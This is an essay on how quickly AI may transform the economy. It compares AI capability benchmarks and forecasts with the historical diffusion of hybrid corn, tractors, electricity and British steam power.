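# How fast will AI change society? Historical lessons from industrial revolutions and their limits

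## What the dispute is about and what "fast" can mean

Many people expect artificial intelligence (AI) to remake the economy, as people once expected of the steam engine, electricity and the computer. Economists, historians of technology and AI researchers disagree about how long this will take. Some expect decades, because steam and electricity took decades. Others expect a few years or less, because AI could do much of the work of putting itself to use. They disagree partly about the evidence, but a good deal of the disagreement comes from the word "fast", which people apply to the progress of AI models in tests, the spread of AI products, and the changes in output, jobs and law that might follow.

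The models have improved within months. The ARC-AGI-3 test gives an AI system interactive puzzles with no stated rules or goal, so it has to explore, remember and plan. When the ARC Prize Foundation launched the test in March 2026, humans could solve every puzzle and the leading models scored under 1%. By early September, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had reached 62.7%, at a cost of $26,000, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. In November, GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3% on the standard setup. It also scored 100%, but only with a special test setup (Hamza Faisal, *ARC Prize 2026*, 2026).

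METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, uses a measure closer to work, which is how long a task can be before AI systems start to fail at it. It pays skilled people to do tasks, mostly in software, and records how long they take. For each model it then fits a curve giving the chance of success, P = 1 / (1 + e^−(a − b·log t)), where t is the human time and a and b are numbers estimated for that model. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines the model's "50% time horizon" as the task length at which P falls to one half. GPT-5, released in August 2025, had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a report for the research organisation RAND (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), cites a horizon of nearly five hours for Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic released in November 2025. In January 2026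 METR (2026) estimated that the horizon had doubled about every 131 days for models since 2023, against every 196 days over the whole record. At the quicker rate, the horizon grows tenfold in a little over 14 months.

Much of this improvement comes from what AI researchers call scaling, which means training much the same kind of model with more computing power, on more data and for longer. Performance then rises at a fairly regular rate. In a February 2026 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*, Anthropic's chief executive added other ingredients: the quality and breadth of the data, a training goal that keeps rewarding improvement however good the model gets, and some techniques that keep a large training run numerically stable. He thinks clever new methods matter very little by comparison. He also said that scores on mathematics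 contests rise by roughly a fixed number of points each time the length of training is multiplied by a given factor, so steady gains require ever larger training runs.

Earlier technologies affected the economy on a different timescale. Electricity raised productivity across US manufacturing only two to four decades after factories began to adopt it, according to historical research that Sarma and colleagues summarise.

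Economists class steam, electricity and computers as "general-purpose technologies", a term that Timothy Bresnahan and Manuel Trajtenberg gave its standard meaning in a 1995 paper. Such a technology is useful in many sectors, keeps improving long after its invention, and makes invention more productive in the sectors that use it. They called this last property "innovational complementarities". For example, a better electric motor raises the payoff to designing new machine tools, and demand from the makers of machine tools raises the payoff to improving the motor. Delay is a natural result, because someone has to come up with the follow-on inventions, and for steam and electricity people had to come up with all of them. People who expect AI to change society slowly tend to treat it as one more general-purpose technology. Those who expect rapid change can accept the label and add that AI may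 produce many of the follow-on inventions itself.

### The stages between a working model and a changed society

*AI as Normal Technology*, by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor (2025), divides the rise of a technology into invention, innovation and diffusion. A review on Jotwell, a site where legal scholars discuss new work, illustrates these stages with law firms: a developer creates a new language model (a program that learns from text to produce text), someone builds it into a legal research tool, and large numbers of firms adopt the tool. Sarma and colleagues instead divide the process into the existence of a capability, its deployment, and the onset of effects on society. Neither scheme separates reorganising work from the gains this eventually brings, and a lot of the delay with electricity came during these stages. A finer division has six stages, all of which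 the law firm example can illustrate.

1. Capability is what a technology can do when someone tests it, whether or not anyone uses it. The model finds the right precedents in a trial run.
2. A usable product exists once a company has turned the model into a research tool that is reliable and cheap enough to sell, and that lawyers can trust with confidential files.
3. Adoption begins when firms buy the tool and lawyers open it. Diffusion is the spread of a technology through a population of users, firms or countries. Counting how many use it at all (extensive use) gives a different picture from counting how much each of them uses it (intensive use).
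4. Reorganisation means that firms change who does what: how many juniors they hire, how they train them, whether they still bill by the hour. Economists call the redesign, training, software and equipment that a technology needs before it pays off complementary investment.
5. Measured productivity rises when the statistics show more legal work for each hour of labour. A stricter yardstick is total factor productivity, which is output per combined unit of labour and capital.
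6. Social and legal adjustment covers the rest. Courts write rules for filings that an AI drafted, law schools change what they teach, and some students choose another career. Institutional lag is the delay between a technology's effects and responses of this kind.

Listing the stages in this order is a simplification. A model that can help an attacker break into computer systems matters before anyone turns it into a product, which is why Sarma and colleagues want safety measures to respond to what models can do, while labour and education policy can wait for signs in the economy. The stages also overlap, because a general-purpose technology keeps improving while people adopt it. Any count of how many years a technology took therefore depends on the starting point. Thomas Newcomen built the first practical steam engine in 1712, about a century before steam moved ships and trains. But the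 wait was only a few years if we count from the high-pressure engines of around 1800, which were light enough to move themselves. With AI, nobody has settled whether to count from the neural networks of 2012, the release of ChatGPT in 2022, or some system still to come.

We also cannot predict the last stage from the first. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), Narayanan and Kapoor argue that social effects emerge from the way people and a technology interact. They cite the popularity of AI companions, which surprised most observers, and the manipulation of elections by AI, which many had thought imminent but which had not happened when they wrote.

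### What the capability figures measure

Capability has the best data of any stage, but even these numbers need careful interpretation. An eight-hour time horizon does not mean that AI can do a day of somebody's job. METR explains that the people whose completion times it measures start without background knowledge, like a new contractor, and that an employee who knew the project would be quicker. Almost all the tasks come from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. Each has a clear success criterion that a computer can check, while most jobs involve other people and vaguer standards. When METR's researchers judged the AI systems' work as a whole, without relying on automatic checks, performance dropped substantially.

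A constant doubling time also need not mean constant progress, because some doublings on the scale are harder than others. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, William Fithian (2026) recalculated the horizons of 26 AI systems on 228 tasks without METR's assumption that difficulty for an AI rises linearly with the logarithm of the time humans take. He found that difficulty barely changes between two-minute and thirty-minute tasks. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

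The trend still seems to be a real regularity. METR treats the human time for each task as known, though it often rests on a handful of attempts. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), a reanalysis on the forum LessWrong, carried the uncertainty in those times through the whole calculation. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variant, but a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons themselves by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The claim that task length doubles every few months is therefore fairly reliable, more so than the claim that a particular model has a horizon of a given number of hours.

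METR has been running out of tasks hard enough to measure the most capable models. By May 2026 it was warning that its existing set gave unreliable results above 16 hours. In November, METR's update *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), some capabilities were still growing exponentially, but performance on tasks that call for judgment lagged behind coding. When METR asked models to design new evaluations of AI, its staff found none of the results useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. The likely reason is that developers can automatically reward a model in training for code that runs or a correct proof, but have no such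 signal for a good choice of research question, or at least none that arrives quickly.

It is unsettled how much this matters outside the laboratory. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Ramez Naam (2026) compared the time horizons predicted from benchmark scores with data from OpenAI and Google on tasks their own staff give to AI. At an 80% success rate, the predicted horizons were 33 times as long as the ones OpenAI observed and 41 times as long as Google's. Naam got his predictions by converting scores on a general capability index into time horizons, so the exact ratios may not hold up. But METR's own caveats give reason to expect a large gap in that direction. This gap is between capability and a usable product, and it arises before any delay from customers being slow to adopt AI or laws being slow to change.

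### Being right about different stages

Sarma and colleagues show how two forecasts can sound contradictory and both come true. In their example, an AI researcher predicts "AGI by 2030" and an economist predicts no major effect on labour until 2045. They define artificial general intelligence, or AGI, as systems that can perform most economically valuable work at or above human level. The researcher is predicting when the first such system will exist, probably only inside the company that built it, while the economist is predicting when enough firms will have bought such systems and reorganised their work around them to affect labour statistics. A gap of fifteen years would be short compared with the time American factories took to adopt electricity.

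The same gap may appear within forecasters' own predictions. In a 2023 survey of AI researchers, the median respondent gave even odds that machines would outperform humans at every task by 2047, while the median date for the full automation of labour was 2116. Question wording may well explain most of this 69-year gap, so it may not be a forecast of how long society will take to catch up. Sarma and colleagues list the gap among the effects of question wording, though they also connect the later date with economic deployment.

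Software engineering, where AI has gone furthest, shows that the same percentage can describe very different claims. Amodei predicted in 2025 that AI would be writing 90% of the lines of code within three to six months. He later told Patel that this had come true at Anthropic and some other companies, but called it "a very weak criterion". He described later stages in which AI writes every line, then does 90% of an engineer's tasks from start to finish, including testing, and then does all of today's tasks. He thought that even the last of these would not put engineers out of work, since they could move to higher-level jobs such as managing the AI systems. In his sequence, a 90% fall in demand for engineers comes later still. People who took his original prediction as a forecast of mass unemployment among programmers had skipped several of these stages.

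Speeds can differ a great deal even within AI development. METR investigated Anthropic in 2026 and found that the company's models had improved about twice as fast between October 2025 and October 2026 as in the twelve months before, probably in large part because AI was now doing much of the research. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Ajeya Cotra (2026) estimated how much faster algorithms would have to improve to produce such a doubling. A model's capability depends on the computing power used to train it multiplied by the efficiency of its algorithms, so the growth rates of the two add. If both had been contributing equally and computing power kept growing at its old pace, algorithms would have to improve three times as fast to double the overall pace. Cotra settles on a range of two to three times as fast.

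Finding better algorithms takes researchers' labour and compute for experiments. Cotra assumes that the two matter about equally, so that the rate of discovery follows the square root of labour times compute. If compute for experiments stays the same, labour has to speed up four to nine times for discovery to go two to three times faster. She raises the estimate to around ten because each further improvement is harder to find than the last. Anthropic's own staff informally reported a speed-up of about twelve. METR redacted most of the evidence that it found most informative, and Cotra calls her figure very uncertain. "Ten times faster", "three times faster" and "twice as fast" could all be honest descriptions of one year at one company, depending on whether the speaker means the researchers, the algorithms or the finished models. How much of that doubling reaches the rest of the economy depends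 on every stage after capability.

### Who expects what

Some of the dispute will remain even with clearer definitions. Sarma and colleagues observe that people with similar training who work in the same organisations and look at the same data often reach very different conclusions.

Jason Crawford, who writes on the history of progress, argued in 2024 that the transition to AI will probably take decades. He noted that farmers were still ploughing with horses two hundred years after Newcomen's steam engine. He also thinks AI could open a new age after the industrial one. If it does, even a transition lasting decades would be the fastest of its size so far, since farming took thousands of years to spread and industry took centuries.

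Narayanan and Kapoor also expect AI's transformative effects to unfold "over decades," as Narayanan puts it in *AI as Normal Technology*, the slides for a talk on their essay. They count electricity and the internet as normal technologies too, so by "normal" they do not mean unimportant. They think most of what generative AI has achieved so far is invention, and that widespread diffusion is still a long way off.

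Amodei's view falls between the camps. He thinks the models' capabilities are growing on a fast exponential, and that their diffusion through the economy follows on another, which he described to Patel as "Not instant, not slow, much faster than any previous technology". He gave a 90% chance of a "country of geniuses in a data center" within ten years. But he said that legal review, security checks and retraining staff would still take time, and that a large food company will adopt a given tool many months after a start-up does.

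The shortest timelines come from people who study AI research itself. One such group is the AI Futures Project, which had already published *AI 2027*, a well-known scenario of very rapid progress. Its members Lifland, Halstead and colleagues wrote in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (November 2026) that they all now expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027 unless developers deliberately slow down. They mean, roughly, AI so capable that a company would rather rely on it and dismiss all its human researchers than employ the best in the world without it. Cotra writes that a naive extrapolation of the current speed-up implies superintelligence, an AI far beyond human ability, within a year. Both forecasts are about what AI will be able to do. Predicting from them that society will be transformed within months or a few years requires the further claim that such systems would themselves build the products,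 win over the users and reorganise the firms. People had to do that work for every earlier technology.

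## How the speed of adoption is measured, and two centuries of data

Economists learned to measure the speed of adoption largely by studying hybrid corn, which seed companies breed by crossing inbred lines. It yields more than the older varieties, which farmers grew from seed saved from their own best plants. American farmers planted hybrids on about 0.1% of their corn acreage in 1933 and on 96.3% in 1960 (Sutch 2008, *Henry Agard Wallace, the Iowa Corn Yield Tests*). Griliches (1957), in *Hybrid Corn*, fitted curves to the share of corn acreage planted with hybrids in each state and in smaller districts. Almost everywhere the curve was S-shaped: few farmers switched at first, then many did within a few years, and then the stragglers followed.

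The districts differed in when the curve began, how steeply it rose and where it levelled off, so Griliches could describe each of them with three numbers, which he called the origin, the slope and the ceiling. If everyone adopts in the end, the curve is

p = 1 / (1 + exp(−b(t − m)))

where p is the share of adopters in year t, m is the year in which that share reaches one half, and b sets the speed. (For a lower ceiling, multiply the right-hand side by it.) This is the logistic curve. Rearranging it gives ln(p / (1 − p)) = b(t − m), so the logarithm of the odds rises by the same amount, b, every year. It equals −2.197 when p is 10% and +2.197 when p is 90%. The climb from 10% to 90%, a common yardstick for the speed of diffusion, therefore takes about 4.39/b years.

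Manuelli and Seshadri, in *Frictionless Technology Diffusion*, calculate from Griliches's estimates that hybrid corn made this climb in 4 to 12 years, depending on the district. Most of the 265 innovations in a survey they cite took longer, between 15 and 30 years, and they also cite an estimate of 54 years for steam locomotives.

Two observations are enough to draw the curve if we assume a ceiling of 100%. Electric motors made up about 5% of the drive capacity of US factories in 1899 and just over half around 1920. If we take the later figure as 53% and the interval as 20 years, the odds rose from 0.053 to 1.13, a factor of about 21. The natural logarithm of that factor is about 3.07, so b is 3.07/20, or 0.153. The climb from 10% to 90% then takes 4.39/0.153, or roughly 29 years, from about 1904 to about 1933. Using exactly 50% and an interval of 21 years gives 31 years instead. Both estimates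 put electric motors near the slow end of the usual range, and they cover only the installation of motors, not the later redesign of factories around them.

The formula is much less useful early in a technology's adoption. While p is small, the curve is practically indistinguishable from exponential growth at rate b, so early data may be enough to estimate the speed of adoption but are almost no help in estimating its ceiling. When 2% of firms have adopted a technology, one that will eventually reach 20% can look just like one that will reach all of them.

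### Why the curve bends

One explanation is imitation. In 1961 the economist Edwin Mansfield studied how quickly firms in four industries took up twelve important innovations after the first firm had adopted them. In his model, a firm is more likely to adopt an innovation the more other firms already use it. The rate of adoption therefore depends on the share of firms that use the innovation, p, the share that don't, 1 − p, and a constant b that sets the speed: dp/dt = b·p·(1 − p). The solution is the logistic curve. Adoption starts slowly because there are few users to copy, and ends slowly because few firms are left to adopt. Stokey (2018) notes that the differences in speed between Mansfield's innovations are explained very well by how profitable the innovation was, how large an investment it required relative to a typical firm's assets, and which industry it belonged to.

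But an S-curve can also arise when everyone knows about the technology from the first day. If a machine pays only on farms above a certain size, that minimum size falls as the machine gets cheaper. At first only a few very large farms buy it. Sales take off when the price is low enough for middling farms, which are the most numerous, and slow again when only the smallest farms remain. In *Technology Diffusion*, Comin and Mestieri (2014) review this explanation alongside imitation and others, such as a herd effect in which early users try rival versions and later users copy their choice. A good fit to the curve does not show which of these was at work.

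The spread of hybrid corn gives some support to both explanations. In *Hybrid Corn and the Economics of Innovation*, Griliches (1960) estimated that hybrids raised yields by 15 to 20% in every region, so the gain in bushels was largest on the best corn land, and farmers there switched fastest. In the dry western parts of Nebraska, Kansas and South Dakota, hybrids levelled off at 30 to 60% of the acreage because the seed was not profitable on poor land. The start of adoption in each area also depended on profit, in this case that of the seed companies. Breeders had to develop separate hybrids for each locality, and companies went first to the areas with the most customers. Good hybrids reached the Corn Belt in the early 1930s and the South only in the mid-1940s, so southern farmers, who look slow on a national chart, had no suitable seed to buy for the first decade.

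Farmers also needed to convince themselves. Almost none planted only hybrid corn the first time, and even latecomers, surrounded by hybrids, usually began with a small part of their land. Griliches thought that learning and profit worked together, since people notice a large difference sooner than a small one. News of a technology can now reach everyone within a day, but a trial on a farm still takes a growing season. Years later, Griliches was not entirely happy with a formula in which adoption depends on time alone. In his thesis he had tried an alternative in which the speed of adoption depended directly on profitability.

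Sutch disputes the profit explanation for the earliest years. The sources for Griliches's 15 to 20% did not cover 1932 to 1936, when the first farmers decided to adopt. In field trials where Iowa farmers grew hybrids next to the old varieties, the hybrids yielded more in nearly all of 166 comparisons. But a higher yield does not guarantee a higher profit, and Sutch concludes that hybrids had no clear economic advantage even in 1936. He credits the early uptake to a campaign by the US Department of Agriculture, whose secretary, Henry Wallace, had founded the largest hybrid seed company. Later adopters, in his account, responded to the droughts of 1934 and 1936, which showed how well one experimental hybrid withstood dry weather, and then to better varieties. His argument mostly concerns how adoption began in Iowa and leaves Griliches's explanation of the differences between regions largely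 intact. It also highlights that the product kept changing, which the logistic curve does not show. When a seed company planted 41 of its popular hybrids, released from 1934 to 1989, side by side, yields rose by an average of 1.16 bushels an acre for each year of later release.

### Adoption lags across countries

Few countries recorded what share of their firms or farms used a given machine. Statistics on quantities, such as the tonnage of steamships or the electricity generated, are far more common, but they combine extensive and intensive use. Card payments per person, for instance, depend on both how many people have a card and how often each of them pays with it. These quantities often do not follow a logistic curve. Comin and Mestieri report that the curve fitted badly for 53% of 3,921 pairs of a technology and a country.

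Comin and Hobijn (2010), in *An Exploration of Technology Diffusion*, used such statistics differently, to estimate adoption lags for 15 technologies, from steamships and railways to mobile phones and the internet, in 166 countries. An adoption lag is the number of years between a technology's invention and a country's first use of it. In their model, a technology arrives as a stream of improved versions, and each new version adds less to what the country can do than the ones before it. The logarithm of the amount in use therefore contains a term proportional to ln(t − T), where T is the year of adoption. The slope of that term is proportional to 1/(t − T), so it is ten times as steep five years after adoption as it is fifty years after. After allowing for national income and a common trend, Comin and Hobijn can infer that a country adopted a technology recently if its curve is still flattening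 quickly. They estimate the general shape of the curve from American data and apply it to the other countries.

Merchant shipping is an example. The American curve for steam and motor ships was already rather flat when the data began, which implies that the US adopted them in about 1813, 25 years after the first US steamboat patent. Argentina's curve was steeper and Japan's steeper still, and their estimated adoption dates are 1868 and 1901. Nigeria's is 1959. Because the method uses the bend in the curve and ignores its height, a small fleet alone does not make a country count as a late adopter.

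Across all countries and technologies, the average lag was 45 years. A draft of the paper, Comin and Hobijn (2008), gives more detail, with an average of 47 years, a median of 35 and a standard deviation of 39. Differences between technologies accounted for 54% of the variance and differences between countries for 18%. Steamships and railways took about a century to reach half the countries in the sample, while personal computers and the internet took less than 15 years. On average, the lag was 4.3 years shorter for a technology invented ten years later.

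The 45-year average is easy to misuse because it combines rich and poor countries, and the United States and Britain adopted much sooner than most. It also measures the time until a technology arrives in a country, which excludes the time it then takes to spread among that country's firms. The estimates depend heavily on the assumed shape of the curve. Of the 1,278 pairs with enough data, 836 gave usable results, and almost a third gave an adoption date more than ten years before the technology was invented. The data also leave out technologies that failed, because governments start to collect statistics on a product only once it has turned out to matter, as Comin and Hobijn (2003) point out in *Cross-Country Technology Adoption*. Bell invented the telephone in 1876, but most countries published no figures on their networks until about 1900.

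Some of the acceleration may also be an artifact of the data, which end in 2003. A technology invented in 1983 could not show a lag of more than twenty years by then, and countries that had not yet adopted it would be missing from the average. But this problem is much smaller for older inventions, and Comin and Hobijn found almost the same trend before 1950 as after it. The shortening of lags therefore looks real, and it began long before computers.

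Comin and Mestieri (2017), in *If Technology Has Arrived Everywhere, Why Has Income Diverged?*, extended the method to 25 technologies in 139 countries and separated when each technology arrived from how intensively it was later used. The table gives some of their estimates. I converted only the last column, which they report in logarithms.

| Technology | Year of invention | Average adoption lag (years) | Intensity of use in the average country (Western level = 100) |
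|---|---|---|---|
| Mechanical spindles | 1779 | 130 | 83 |
| Steam and motor ships | 1788 | 110 | 75 |
| Railway freight | 1825 | 69 | 72 |
| Telephone | 1876 | 49 | 34 |
| Electricity | 1882 | 47 | 48 |
| Cars | 1885 | 36 | 27 |
| Personal computers | 1973 | 14 | 55 |
| Mobile phones | 1973 | 14 | 48 |
| Internet | 1983 | 6 | 47 |

The lags shrank by a little over 1% for each later year of invention, which halves them about every 65 years. They shrank faster outside the West than within it, so new technologies now reach different countries at more similar times. Extending the fitted line far beyond the data, to a technology invented in 2022, would give a typical lag of about eight years. This is a rough guide at best, because the year of invention explains only 40% of the variation in lags and people disagree about when AI was invented. Still, if AI follows the historical pattern, it should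 reach most countries much sooner after its invention than electricity did.

The gap in intensity of use between Western countries and the rest, by contrast, widened. Comin and Mestieri estimate that it grew by about 0.5% for each year later that a technology was invented, even after allowing for differences in income. In the table, most of the drop falls between the early nineteenth-century technologies and all later ones, but Comin and Mestieri found that a steady decline fits better than a single break around 1860. They calculate that the two trends together account for about three quarters of the growth in the income gap between Western and other countries since 1820, with late arrival mattering more in the nineteenth century and low intensity in the twentieth. A map of the countries where people can use a technology would not show the differences in intensity.

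### Charts of the years to 100 million users

The best-known evidence that AI is spreading at record speed is a chart of how long products took to reach 100 million users. In early 2023 Time magazine gave the figures as two months for OpenAI's ChatGPT, nine months for TikTok and two and a half years for Instagram. AI Impacts' *How popular is ChatGPT?* traced the ChatGPT number to Similarweb, a company that estimates web traffic. According to a later study by OpenAI's economic research team and the economist David Deming, quoted by the website Lenz, ChatGPT passed 100 million weekly logged-in users only after a year. Both figures can be right, because the first counts anyone who visited in a month and the second counts people who logged in during a week, but the second makes the time to 100 million users six times as long.

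Charts that go back to the telephone have a bigger problem, because telephone companies had to string wires to every customer and early computer users had to buy an expensive machine. In *GenAI's adoption puzzle*, Evans calls such comparisons skewed because "ChatGPT is just a website", which people can open on devices they already own, over existing networks. The basic version is also free. A fairer comparison for electricity would start once every house was wired and the power company was giving away lamps. Counting users rather than the share of people who use a technology distorts the picture further, because the population has grown. The United States had about 76 million people in 1900, so even if every American had owned a telephone, there would have been fewer than 100 million users in the country.

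The charts also count people who only try a product as adopters. Threads, a social network that Meta launched in July 2023, signed up 100 million people in five days, much faster than ChatGPT did. Within weeks, the average time American users spent on it each day had fallen from 21 minutes to about six, according to The Conversation. Evans sees a similar weakness in chatbots, whose weekly users often don't use them every day. Comin and Mestieri note in their review that the older research on firms has the same flaw, because it counts a company as an adopter whether one employee uses the technology or all of them do.

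Even so, AI may well be spreading quickly. Epoch AI's *After the ChatGPT Moment* argues that people are adopting it faster than most earlier technologies. Testing this means comparing adoption as a share of the same population, then looking at how much those people use AI.

### The tractor: friction or sensible waiting

If adoption is slow by a fair measure, the cause could be an obstacle such as ignorance, lack of credit or habit. Or the technology might not yet be worth having for most people, who would then be right to wait. The distinction matters for AI because removing obstacles speeds up adoption only in the first case. Economists have debated these two explanations most thoroughly for the American farm tractor.

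Farmers kept more than 26 million horses and mules in 1920 and still had about 3 million in 1960. The price of a tractor had fallen sharply by 1920, but it was no lower in the 1940s, when adoption took off, than in the 1920s. If tractors were worth buying at that price in 1945, farmers seem to have missed out by not buying them twenty years earlier.

Manuelli and Seshadri answer that both tractors and the cost of using horses changed. Using data on almost all models sold between 1919 and 1955, they estimate that the quality of the average tractor more than doubled while its price hardly changed. Horses took a lot of labour to work and look after, so they were a reasonable choice only while labour was cheap. Farm wages stagnated until about 1930, fell by half in the next four years, and doubled between 1940 and 1950. Expected improvements also gave farmers a reason to wait, because a better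 model lowers the resale value of the tractor they already own.

Manuelli and Seshadri modelled farmers who face no obstacles to adoption, can rent any machine by the year, and always choose the most profitable mix of tractors, horses and labour. With actual prices, wages and tractor quality as inputs, the model closely reproduced the S-shaped rise in tractor numbers from 1910 to 1960. With wages held at their 1910 level, it predicted about 30% too few tractors in the late 1950s. With quality held at its 1910 level, it also predicted far too few. Manuelli and Seshadri conclude that an S-curve need not reflect obstacles to adoption, and that a researcher who treats a 1910 tractor as equal to a 1960 one will wrongly find that farmers were slow to adopt.

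The result is less decisive than it sounds because the researchers chose some of the model's parameters to match the number of tractors relative to farm output in 1910 and 1960. Only the path between those years tests the model. The model also shows horses disappearing faster after 1940 than they did. The researchers say it is an open question how far the finding applies to other technologies, though they point to diesel locomotives and nuclear power as similar cases.

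An older explanation for the slow adoption of tractors is that farmers lacked credit. In 1991 the historian Sally Clarke calculated that a tractor paid for itself on Corn Belt farms of more than 100 acres, yet only about half of those farms had one in 1929. Tractors were scarcer where farmers had little cash and large mortgages, and she attributed the surge in adoption in the 1930s to the New Deal's price supports and loans. Gross (2017) objects in *Scale versus Scope in the Diffusion of New Technology* that farmers in North and South Dakota led adoption in the 1920s even though foreclosure rates there were close to 50%.

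Gross thinks both explanations leave out the limits of early tractors. Ford's Fordson, which accounted for three quarters of US tractor sales in the early 1920s, sat too low to drive through growing corn without crushing it. A 1922 study found that tractors of this type could do 77% of the field work for common grains but only 38% for row crops such as corn. A corn farm with a tractor still needed four to six horses for the remaining work, and five or six could run the whole farm without one, so a tractor replaced almost no horses. Wheat farmers bought tractors in the 1920s, and corn farmers followed in the 1930s, after International Harvester had brought out the Farmall, a high-wheeled model that could handle both kinds of crop. The pattern across counties remains when Gross controls for farm size, financial conditions and New Deal relief.

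This supports Manuelli and Seshadri's view that farmers had good reason to wait, but it traces the delay to the manufacturers. Manuelli and Seshadri take the quality of tractors as given and do not ask why it improved so slowly. Gross argues that manufacturers had too little incentive to develop a versatile tractor, because much of the benefit would go to the makers of the implements that farmers attached to it. Ford had no project to develop one, and International Harvester's executives voted in 1921 to stop funding theirs, the Farmall, which survived on money that the company's president had set aside. Gross estimates that the Midwest would have had about 26% more tractors in 1930 if early models had spread as fast in corn country as in wheat country.

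## Steam power and cotton machinery in Britain

The first steam engines, like the first tractors, could do only a small part of the work that later ones did. In Thomas Newcomen's engine of 1712, a rocking beam connected a piston in an upright cylinder to a pump rod in a mine shaft. Steam filled the cylinder, and a jet of cold water condensed it, leaving a partial vacuum. Atmospheric pressure then pushed the piston down, which lifted the rod at the other end of the beam. Newcomen's engine could drain a deep mine if the owner fitted a longer rod, whereas Thomas Savery's slightly older engine sucked the water up directly and could raise it only about 20 feet.

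The Newcomen engine's great weakness was its fuel consumption, because every stroke cooled the cylinder and the next charge of steam had to reheat it. *Steam as a General Purpose Technology* (Crafts, 2004) puts its consumption at about 30 pounds of coal per horsepower per hour. That was tolerable at coal mines, where fuel cost next to nothing, and in the tin and copper mines of Cornwall, where drainage was valuable enough to pay for the coal. Builders put up only about a hundred Newcomen engines before the patent expired in 1733. The piston also moved too jerkily to turn machinery. Until the 1780s, factory owners who wanted steam power nearly always used the engine to pump water uphill to feed a water wheel (*The Steam Revolution*, 2021).

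James Watt reduced the steam engine's fuel use by condensing the used steam in a separate vessel, so the cylinder stayed hot. He patented this separate condenser in 1769 and had a full-sized engine working by 1775. Coal consumption fell to 12.5 pounds, which made steam power affordable in places far from a coalfield, such as the south-east of England, where hardly anyone had installed a Newcomen engine.

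Fixing the jerky motion took a few more years. In 1780 James Pickard patented the use of a crank and flywheel to turn a shaft. His patent kept Watt from using the obvious solution, so Watt devised a different gear, and in 1782 he patented an engine in which steam pushed the piston from both sides in turn. This engine ran smoothly enough to drive cotton machinery directly, and a mill that used one no longer had to stand beside a river.

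Watt's engines were still too heavy to move themselves, because they used steam at little more than atmospheric pressure and each needed a condenser, an air pump and a large beam. In the late 1790s Richard Trevithick built engines that ran on high-pressure steam and released it into the air, so he could leave out all three parts. His engines were small and cheap to install, and they made locomotives possible. They were less attractive to owners of large mills because they burned more coal, about 25% more than Watt's according to Nuvolari in *The theory and practice of steam engineering in Britain and France, 1800-1850*.

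High pressure could also save fuel when engineers combined it with a condenser. Cornish mines, which paid the most for coal, adopted these engines early in the nineteenth century. Lancashire's mill owners had cheap coal and needed an engine that ran reliably, so they switched only after the Lancashire boiler, invented in the early 1840s, made high pressure practical for them. Coal consumption dropped to about 5 pounds by the middle of the century and 2 pounds by the early twentieth. The mill owners seem to have had good reason to wait, like the corn farmers who kept their horses in the 1920s.

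Railways spread quickly once they were possible. The first major line, between Liverpool and Manchester, opened in 1830, and by the early 1850s Britain had about 7,000 miles of track. Steamships spread more slowly because the coal for a long voyage left too little room for cargo. When a ship first crossed the Atlantic under continuous steam power in 1838, marine engines burned about 10 pounds of coal per horsepower per hour. By 1870 they burned a quarter as much, but a steamer still could not profitably sail much further than 3,500 miles. Steam voyages from Britain to the Far East and California became profitable only in the 1890s, with better engines and light steel hulls.

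### How much power steam supplied

Most figures for the total come from the historian John Kanefsky. The table gives his estimates, as Crafts reports them, and the shares calculated from them. The costs are for a cotton mill near cheap coal, except the first, which is for a Newcomen engine at a mine.

| Year | Steam (horsepower) | Water (horsepower) | Steam's share of steam, water and wind | Yearly cost of one steam horsepower |
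|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1760 | 5,000 | 70,000 | 6% | £33.5 |
| 1800 | 35,000 | 120,000 | 21% | £20.4 |
| 1830 | 165,000 | 165,000 | 47% | £20.4 |
| 1870 | 2,060,000 | 230,000 | 90% | £8.0 |
| 1907 | 9,659,000 | 178,000 | 98% | £4.0 (1910) |

Steam drew level with water only in 1830, more than sixty years after Watt's patent. Between 1760 and 1870 the odds of steam (its share of power divided by the remaining share) rose from 0.0625 to 8.6, a factor of about 137. On a logistic curve, this implies a growth rate of ln(137)/110, or about 0.045 a year, at which steam's share takes about 98 years to climb from 10% to 90%. The same calculation for electric motors in US factories gave roughly 30 years. Steam's cost explains much of the delay. It did not fall between 1800 and 1830, and a good water wheel remained competitive for many purposes. Water power more than tripled between 1760 and 1870.

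Kanefsky's later figures are probably too low. He relied partly on returns that inspectors collected under the Factory Acts, which until 1860 covered little besides textile mills. Bottomley (2024), in *Stationary steam power in the United Kingdom, 1800–70*, used manufacturers' registers, newspapers, tax records and trade directories to list the engines in Suffolk, a farming county. He found 66 engines there in 1850, where the inspectors had reported three. For 1870 he found nearly three times as much horsepower as they did. Extending his results to the whole country, he estimates that the United Kingdom had 3.3 million horsepower of stationary steam engines in 1870, about 60% more than Kanefsky estimated.

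One rural county is limited evidence for a national total, although Bottomley's assumptions tend to produce an undercount and he leaves out the portable engines that many farmers used. His list also confirms that steam arrived late in rural areas, since Suffolk had only 16 known engines in 1837. After that, the county's steam horsepower doubled every six or seven years, which Bottomley attributes mainly to coal getting cheaper as coastal shipping improved.

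### Horses and the railways

A new technology can at first raise demand for the one it will later replace. Railways took long-distance traffic away from horses, but horses still had to haul goods between the station and the farm or shop, and more rail traffic meant more of this work. In the United States, the agricultural census of 1860 noted an "extraordinary increase in the number of horses" and said that railways tended to raise both their number and their value. Anyone who judged the engine's effect on horses from the first thirty years of railways would have got its direction wrong. *The hand-loom weaver and the power loom* describes a similar pattern among handloom weavers, who got more work from cheap machine-made yarn before the power loom took it away.

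### Why steam hardly showed in the growth figures

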